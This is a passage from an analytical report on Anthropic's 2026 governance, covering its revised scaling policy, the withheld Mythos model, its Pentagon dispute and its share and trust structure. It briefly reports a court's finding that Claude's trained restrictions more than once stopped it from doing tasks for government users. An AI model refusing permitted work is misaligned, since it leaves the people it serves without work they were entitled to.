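Investors may also have given Anthropic a reason to make the old pledge. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Anthropic had used its commitments to win over investors who cared about safety, though he said he couldn't confirm this. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first large round came well before the policy. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the pledge helped Anthropic raise money while it was easy to keep, and the company dropped it as it became harder to keep.

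Investors did not need to ask for the change. Anthropic's managers knew that a long pause would hurt sales and make it harder to raise money for computing power. They could reach the decision investors would have wanted just by asking what would keep Anthropic at the frontier.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and he agrees. The evidence is better than in the older dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, because this promise was in writing. Anthropic's staff also defended it as firm. When a critic complained that the policy was vague about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him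 more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from government-backed hackers.

Karnofsky replies that he always saw the policy as a first attempt that Anthropic would improve. He argues that binding promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do things that are bad for safety, and that people should judge a revision by whether it helps. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Thomas goes further, saying that many employees, himself included, showed poor judgment in presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they should have.

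These two readings overlap. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. The main disagreement is about what such a promise is for. Karnofsky wants a policy that helps a well-meaning company set good priorities. His critics wanted one that would hold even if the company's judgment worsened or money began to influence it. A policy that the company's managers can revise whenever they think it would help can give little protection against either.

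Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but warmed to it as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and then use the exception for careless competitors, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. They liked the Risk Reports, especially because these cover internal models, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

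They also argued that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. These proposals are a good test of the official explanation, because competition may explain why Anthropic won't promise to stop for years but not why it can't promise a minimum safety budget.

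Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic had found the old thresholds hard to apply, but they at least required someone to decide on a particular date whether the company had crossed one.

### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

The rewrite kept one such threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but Anthropic revised the threshold's definition twice more. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace of AI progress, not its researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity may not double progress.

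Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic looks at the overall pace because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, so a lab could automate much of its research without meeting the threshold if other factors kept progress at the normal rate.

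METR tested Anthropic's judgment on this threshold by reviewing part of the company's August *Risk Report* (2026), using a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. The outside review produced a valuable public disagreement, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind it.

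Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the statement from an amendment to the company's S-1, where Anthropic said it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

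This was roughly the threshold Karnofsky had expected to force a pause under the old policy. The old rules applied to individual models, so Anthropic might have argued that they didn't yet require a pause. But the pledge covered training as well as release, and the declaration was about models the company expected to build. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would at least have had to explain, eight days before pricing its shares, why it wasn't pausing. Under the new policy, it could declare the threshold met without promising to pause.

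Karnofsky can reasonably claim this as a success, since he had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once honesty no longer had such serious consequences. His critics can reply that the declaration was easier to make because it had so few consequences. Appendix A would require a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that its competitors were all safe.

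### What the policy still forbids

The new policy does stop Anthropic from doing some things that would be good for business. The company can't remove its costly filters for biological and chemical weapons. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model significantly increases certain risks, so it can't keep such a model secret for long. It also can't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

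The policy allows Anthropic to train or sell a model that it considers dangerous in absolute terms, but the company would have to admit the danger and explain why the benefits justified it. If it relied heavily on comparisons with rivals, it would also need the approval of the board and the Trust. Those steps could embarrass the company and might lead the board to refuse. Amodei makes a broader promise in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that promise is not part of the policy, and he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

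Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so breaking the policy wouldn't necessarily break that law.

Anthropic can still choose to be cautious where its policy doesn't require it. On November 30, 2026, it said it would delay its newest model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorized hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Nothing in Appendix A clearly required the delay, so it looks more like a decision by the company's leaders than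 the result of a rule.

In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for a long time at significant cost. The six-week delay is probably too short to qualify, and investors didn't seem to regard it as costly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

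## Withholding Claude Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms

The six-week delay of November 2026 was Anthropic's second that year. Earlier, it had kept Claude Mythos Preview off the open market for months because the model was so good at hacking. In the same period, it refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, and the government tried to cut off a large part of its business. Amodei cites both decisions as evidence that Anthropic accepts commercial losses for safety.

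### What Mythos Preview could do, and who got it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, it was most concerned about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic claimed the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's (2026) *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

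Anyone with the model could have looked for the same flaws in order to attack people. So Anthropic first gave it to organizations that maintain or protect important software, through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, counts 12 founding organizations, including Anthropic, and about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and later extended the project to about 150 more organizations. Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the limited release.

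Amodei says the delay lasted four months. He wrote on X in October that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). But labs normally test a new model for some weeks before selling it, so part of the time between February and April would have passed anyway. The wait after the April announcement was closer to two months.

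The June release evidently covered other models of the same class, because Anthropic still limits the models named Mythos to vetted organizations. Some of the later restrictions weren't Anthropic's choice. According to the announcement log on Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until the government approved access for a set of American organizations.

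### What the delay cost

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The test scores make this plausible. On a common test of fixing real software bugs, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, then only two months old. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, it scored 97.6% against 42.3%. While Anthropic held the model back, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 and led on public scores. But Anthropic kept some of its lead. In June, the month of the general release, a Claude model was the first to reach a new high score on the index Raschka uses.

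The lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, or from about $1.2 billion to $3.9 billion a month. If a wider release would have raised sales by 10% for four months, Anthropic gave up roughly $500 million to $1.6 billion, but the 10% is a guess. Anthropic also had other strong models to sell in those months, including Claude Opus 4.8.

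Anthropic may not have had enough chips to sell Mythos Preview widely in any case. It charged partners $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. That price suggests each request needs a lot of computing power, although Anthropic may simply have charged what partners would pay. The company's sales also more than tripled in about three months, so it would probably have struggled to serve such a model to everyone.

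The limited release had commercial benefits too. Some of the world's largest companies got an early trial of Anthropic's most expensive product and had to pay once their credits ran out. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model that customers couldn't buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Readers learned from it that Anthropic had a better model than any on the market. The delay evidently didn't deter investors, who put $65 billion into the company in May while the general release was still on hold.

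Withholding a release also hurts a lab less than holding back training. Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview in its own work, including on the next model, while keeping it from the public. The delay reduced the income Anthropic could spend on computing power, but didn't necessarily slow its research.

Despite these drawbacks, the delay gave defenders a head start of several months. In October, about six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Willison had expected similar abilities to spread soon, and he considered the restriction necessary for that reason. A delay by one company can work in such a case even if rivals don't stop, because later models can't exploit the flaws that Glasswing members repaired in those six months.

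### The earlier decision in 2022

Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race, a goal it couldn't reach alone. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on an Indian investor's podcast in February 2026, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive."

The 2022 delay lasted more than half a year, longer than the one in 2026, and Anthropic was much smaller at the time. It had no older product to sell in the meantime and no paying partners, and it got no public credit for holding back because few people knew Claude existed. By these measures, Anthropic sacrificed more in 2022, so that delay is better evidence that its founders would give up an advantage for safety.

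It is less clear that Anthropic's leaders knew how much they were giving up. ChatGPT's success surprised most of the industry, including many people at OpenAI. In 2022, Anthropic's leaders could reasonably have expected to lose only a modest lead in a market that barely existed. Despite the delay, Anthropic raised $450 million the following spring, and it later overtook OpenAI in sales by concentrating on businesses. An early hit with consumers might have pulled the company toward a less profitable market, though that wasn't the reason for the delay.

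### What the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic had worked with the military before the dispute and wanted to continue. It signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), and was the first leading AI company to handle classified information. But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a human decision.

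The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their models. Officials said Anthropic's two exceptions were unnecessary because the uses they ruled out were already illegal. If that was true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting them. The two sides were really arguing about whether a model's maker or the government decides what the military may do with it.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been poor for months. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Amodei hypothetically about using Claude to stop missiles headed for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. The two sides later disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. In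 mid-February the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off, although an official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government work.

Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk," a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also ordered military contractors and their partners to stop doing business with the company, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports.

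That order threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power as well as its contract. Amazon and Google, which provide much of that computing power, also do business with the military. If Hegseth could have enforced the order as written, both might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts doubted he had that power, and that the formal designation ended up covering only work on defense contracts. Still, Hegseth had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew it was risking much more than $200 million.

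### Two courts and two designations

The department had used two different laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to fight in two courts. It has done well in California and badly in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in a federal court in California |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the second designation |
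| Early June | The Defense Department reviews that designation and keeps it |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic and makes her block permanent |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the administration and had no real basis to think the company would sabotage its own model. She held that this violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Her ruling is still in effect, and CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes it as permanently barring the rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

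The D.C. Circuit majority saw *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) as a contract dispute. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. In his view, this gave the department good reason to doubt that Claude would work when the military needed it.

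Judge Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main ways safety-focused labs make it safe. If the majority's reading stands, the government can treat those refusals as grounds for excluding the lab.

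As of November 20, the full court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

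### The business Anthropic lost

Three Anthropic executives described the damage in court filings in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main figures:

- The company expected to lose more than $150 million a year at once from existing and planned defense contracts.
- One partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended expected sales of more than $100 million.
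- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut a $10 million contract in half.

These come to about $450 million, or a little over 2% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time, which Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put at $19 billion. The total is crude, because it mixes yearly income with deals that might never have closed. But finance chief Krishna Rao said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," depending on how many customers interpreted the order as broadly as possible. He also expected Anthropic to pay more to raise money.

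Anthropic filed these statements while asking for an emergency order, so it had a strong incentive to stress the harm. But in April the appeals judges in Washington called the harm "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted in longform.social's *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Later results were far better than Rao had feared. 凤凰网 reported that run-rate revenue was $70 billion by August. His warning may still have been right, because Judge Lin blocked the widest measures after a month. If she had ruled the other way, many more customers might have left, so refusing the Pentagon's terms was riskier than the results suggest.

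### The goodwill it won

Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported a record number of new users in a day. Supporters wrote thanks in chalk outside its offices. Mathews (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes."

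The financial value of this is uncertain. Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses, and a business choosing a coding tool probably cares less about the company's stand on surveillance than a person choosing an app. Anthropic's chief commercial officer said that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Sales had also been growing very fast before the dispute. Run-rate revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in the few weeks up to March 4, too soon for the new supporters to have made much difference.

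Many Anthropic employees had joined because of its reputation for safety. Some investors told Reuters that giving in to the administration would alienate a core group of staff and the consumers who had come to Claude because of Amodei's stance. By late February, accepting the Pentagon's terms would also have harmed Anthropic, so the refusal is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than the size of the threat suggests.

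It isn't clear that the refusal changed what the military can do with AI. OpenAI made a deal for classified work within hours and said its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the refusal may have helped make them standard, but if they are looser, the Pentagon just found a more flexible supplier.

### Investors asked for a settlement

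Several of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to resolve his dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters reported that he discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were also in touch with Anthropic's executives. Some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. They mainly wanted to avoid a ban on Claude at all Pentagon contractors. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

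No investor is reported to have threatened to withhold money or demanded that Anthropic drop its two limits. Investors told executives that they still supported the company, but they did very little for it in public. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon chief Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon had billions of dollars in Anthropic, but it also had its own relationship with the government to protect. Not all of the silence was reluctance, since another investor said that Anthropic had asked it to stay silent.

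Mathews spoke to six of Anthropic's smaller investors, whose views differed. One said he disagreed with the company's position, and another respected it but thought that America's adversaries would develop the same weapons with fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. None of the six could have changed much, since Anthropic had about 270 investors and the largest had the most influence.

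Amodei kept both limits. This is one of the few known cases in which Anthropic held its position on safety while major investors pressed it to move toward a customer's. But they pressed gently, and the company had closed a $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier, so it could risk disappointing them for a while. Shortly after that round, Amodei had said that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible" (Fortune, 2026), and he mentioned trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year.

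Raising money didn't become noticeably harder afterwards. In May, less than three months after Hegseth's order, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about two and a half times its February valuation. That was about 20 times yearly revenue, down from 27. Fear of the government may have contributed to the drop, but investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, because it has less room to grow. Anthropic still warned of the political fallout in its prospectus that autumn, but public investors bought the shares.

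### Amodei's list of costly choices

When Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, he links to his October post on X. The post answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether the company still lived up to its mission. Amodei listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said were good for safety and costly to the business. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

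| What Anthropic did | Likely cost | Why the cost may have been smaller, or what it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Backed California's SB 53 and other state laws | Worse relations with the Trump administration | Its largest rivals must follow the same rules |
| Put strict biological filters on its models | Computing power and frustrated biologists | Some rivals now have similar filters |
| Held back Mythos-class models | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity, large paying partners and less demand on its chips |
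| Published Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Some political goodwill | Influence on the policy debate |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | Defense contracts and some nervous customers | New users and loyal staff |
| Supported export controls | Friction with Nvidia, a supplier and investor | Chinese competitors get fewer chips |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Their payments | Chinese labs find it harder to study and copy Claude |
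| Published long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time and some confidential information | Customers' trust, and California law now requires some of this |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the listing valuation, if the 5% refers to the whole company | Goodwill, with no effect on the pace of its work |

All nine happened, and most involved some sacrifice. The Pentagon dispute and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies are the clearest cases, because Anthropic turned away identifiable customers who were willing to pay. The filters also seem to lose Anthropic some business. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict they are and that competitors use this to win customers. But Anthropic's safety policy requires protections of this kind, so it had less choice about them than it would appear from the list.

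Other entries fit the claim poorly. A company gives up very little by publishing an essay. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors more than they hurt Anthropic, even if Amodei supports them on principle. The stock gift may be worth the most money, but it comes out of shareholders' stakes in the company, and it neither delays a model nor makes one safer.

Mowshowitz accepts that the choices came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, including some that outsiders can't easily see, forced Anthropic to make several of them. He doesn't say which ones, but withholding Mythos Preview could be one if the company was short of chips.

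Calvin's own list also had nine items, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled three other items better, including its draft of a federal AI law. He described the computing deals, research spending and chip team as ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier.

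Ordinary business affects how much caution will cost later. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and withhold Mythos Preview partly because its revenue was growing faster than its costs. Each new contract for computing power raises the revenue it needs, so a refusal that cost 2% of revenue in March 2026 would be harder to bear in a year when those contracts came due and growth had slowed.

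## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power of shareholders

The investors who wanted Anthropic to settle with the Pentagon could do little more than ask. At most companies, unhappy shareholders can replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. Anthropic began to limit that power in 2023, when it gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose some of its directors. When it went public in November 2026, it also gave seven of its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. Both arrangements make it harder for investors to push Anthropic to move faster, but only the Trust gives people without a stake in the company a way to slow it down.

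### The 2023 design

Anthropic set up the Trust because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, and it wanted most of its directors to answer partly to people other than investors. It wrote that the Trust could, for example, give leaders a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting a quick launch above everything else. The company didn't expect the trustees to get involved in day-to-day business.

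The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. According to Morley and colleagues, Class T at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the main terms in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under those terms, the Trust would gain the right to elect a third director in May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years early.

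Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. They can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need, though it can withhold some, such as customers' confidential information.

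The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The trustees can't veto such a sale themselves, so they would have to persuade their directors to oppose it, and five days is very little time to do that when they all have other jobs.

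### The shareholders' failsafe

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and expected to make most changes to it with the trustees' agreement. For the failsafe, which let shareholders act without the trustees, the charter gave two ways to reach the required majority, and both became harder in November 2025:

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each voting separately | More than half of the founders' voting stock, more than half of the Series A stock and more than half of the votes of other preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the votes of other preferred stock |
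| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

Preferred stock is the kind investors usually buy in private funding rounds. The Series A was Anthropic's first round, in 2021. The Trust's own stock didn't count toward either route.

The first route always needed the founders' support. If seven founders had held equal amounts of stock, four could have supplied the required majority before November 2025. After that, it would have taken six, because five would have held only 71% of the founders' stock. They would also have needed the support of the 2021 investors and most of the later investors with voting shares.

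Outside investors could have used the second route without any founder's support only if the founders held no more than 25% of the votes, a limit that fell to 15% in November 2025. Anthropic didn't publish how the votes were divided in those years, but its 2026 filings allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares, or about 1.7 billion in all. Just before the listing, the company had about 17 billion shares. Assuming that Amazon's loans had already turned into shares, nearly 6 billion of these belonged to Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund and carried no general votes. That leaves the founders with about 15% of the votes.

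On those figures, nearly every other voting shareholder would have had to vote together to reach 85%. So the founders could probably have blocked investors from changing the Trust, but they couldn't have changed it themselves without investors' help or the trustees' consent.

Changing the Trust's section of the charter also required the votes of 75% of the directors, or four out of five. Once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree. The trustees could also remove any director they had elected who planned to vote for a change they opposed. These rules look like strong protection, and the charter's critics gave Anthropic some credit for them.

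They were more worried about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic hadn't published by early October 2026. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement. An earlier post by AI Lab Watch's author, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had complained that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

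The same writer also worried that a clause letting the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust's rules could give investors indirect power over the Trust. In an update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the writer reported that an independent person had said such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. That is plausible, because the Trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it.

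### Three years of appointments

The trustees were slow to use their powers. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. They gained the power to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third in November, but Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, didn't join the board until May 2025. Anthropic's defenders reply that these were the earliest possible dates, not deadlines, and that a careful search takes months.

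The Trust also had vacancies. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, left the Trust in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April. The remaining three trustees didn't replace either of them for some time.

The Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board that month (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). Anthropic didn't announce who had chosen him, but loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, also joined as one of the Trust's directors. By that spring, directors chosen by the Trust held four of the seven seats, about a year and a half after it had gained the right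 to a majority.

They soon lost that majority. Kreps resigned in May, and by early October the trustees hadn't replaced him. This left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, the shareholder-elected directors could have prevailed over the Trust's three in most votes. There is no sign that they did, but the trustees could have removed that possibility by filling the seat.

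Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only original trustee who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant.

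None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees can choose good directors without being AI researchers, but they may have to judge whether a director has accepted a weak technical argument for releasing a dangerous model. That would be harder for this group than for one that included a safety researcher.

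Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move doesn't show that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but trustees who might later take a well-paid job there aren't as free of financial interest as the design assumes. A rule that made former trustees wait a few years before joining the company would reduce this problem and have few drawbacks.

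Outsiders know very little about what the trustees have changed. Anthropic credits them with appointing Kreps and Hastings, and they reportedly encouraged the limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's leaders may have wanted to limit the release anyway, so the trustees' encouragement is weak evidence of influence. The trustees also had a right to be consulted on the Responsible Scaling Policy, so they could have objected when the company dropped the pledge to pause. If they objected, they didn't do so publicly.

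The trustees are not known to have removed a director or stopped something that Anthropic's management wanted, so investors, employees and the public have to guess how the Trust would act in a serious conflict. This doesn't prove the critics right, because a safeguard meant for emergencies may go unused for years.

### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The founders had never had extra votes before. The company that went public two months later had five classes of common stock:

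| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
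| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The general vote elects the three directors the Trust doesn't choose and decides most other questions that go to shareholders. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote."

Class F consists of a single share, which Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah own through a company called Founder LLC. Ben Mann isn't among them, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

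The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them can outvote all the other shareholders. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders own only about 9% of the company's stock, but their Class A shares bring their part of the general vote to roughly 57% if they all agree. They can sell or give away nearly all of those Class A shares and still keep 50.1% of the vote, which new stock can't dilute.

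The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days, so three founders could keep the share in existence. If a majority of those three is enough to direct its vote, two people could control most decisions that go to shareholders.

Class N keeps Anthropic's largest business partners out of the general vote. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, not counting the extra shares that the banks sold. The private buyers at the listing, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N. If one of these companies sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with votes, but the buyer would only join the group that shares the 49.9%.

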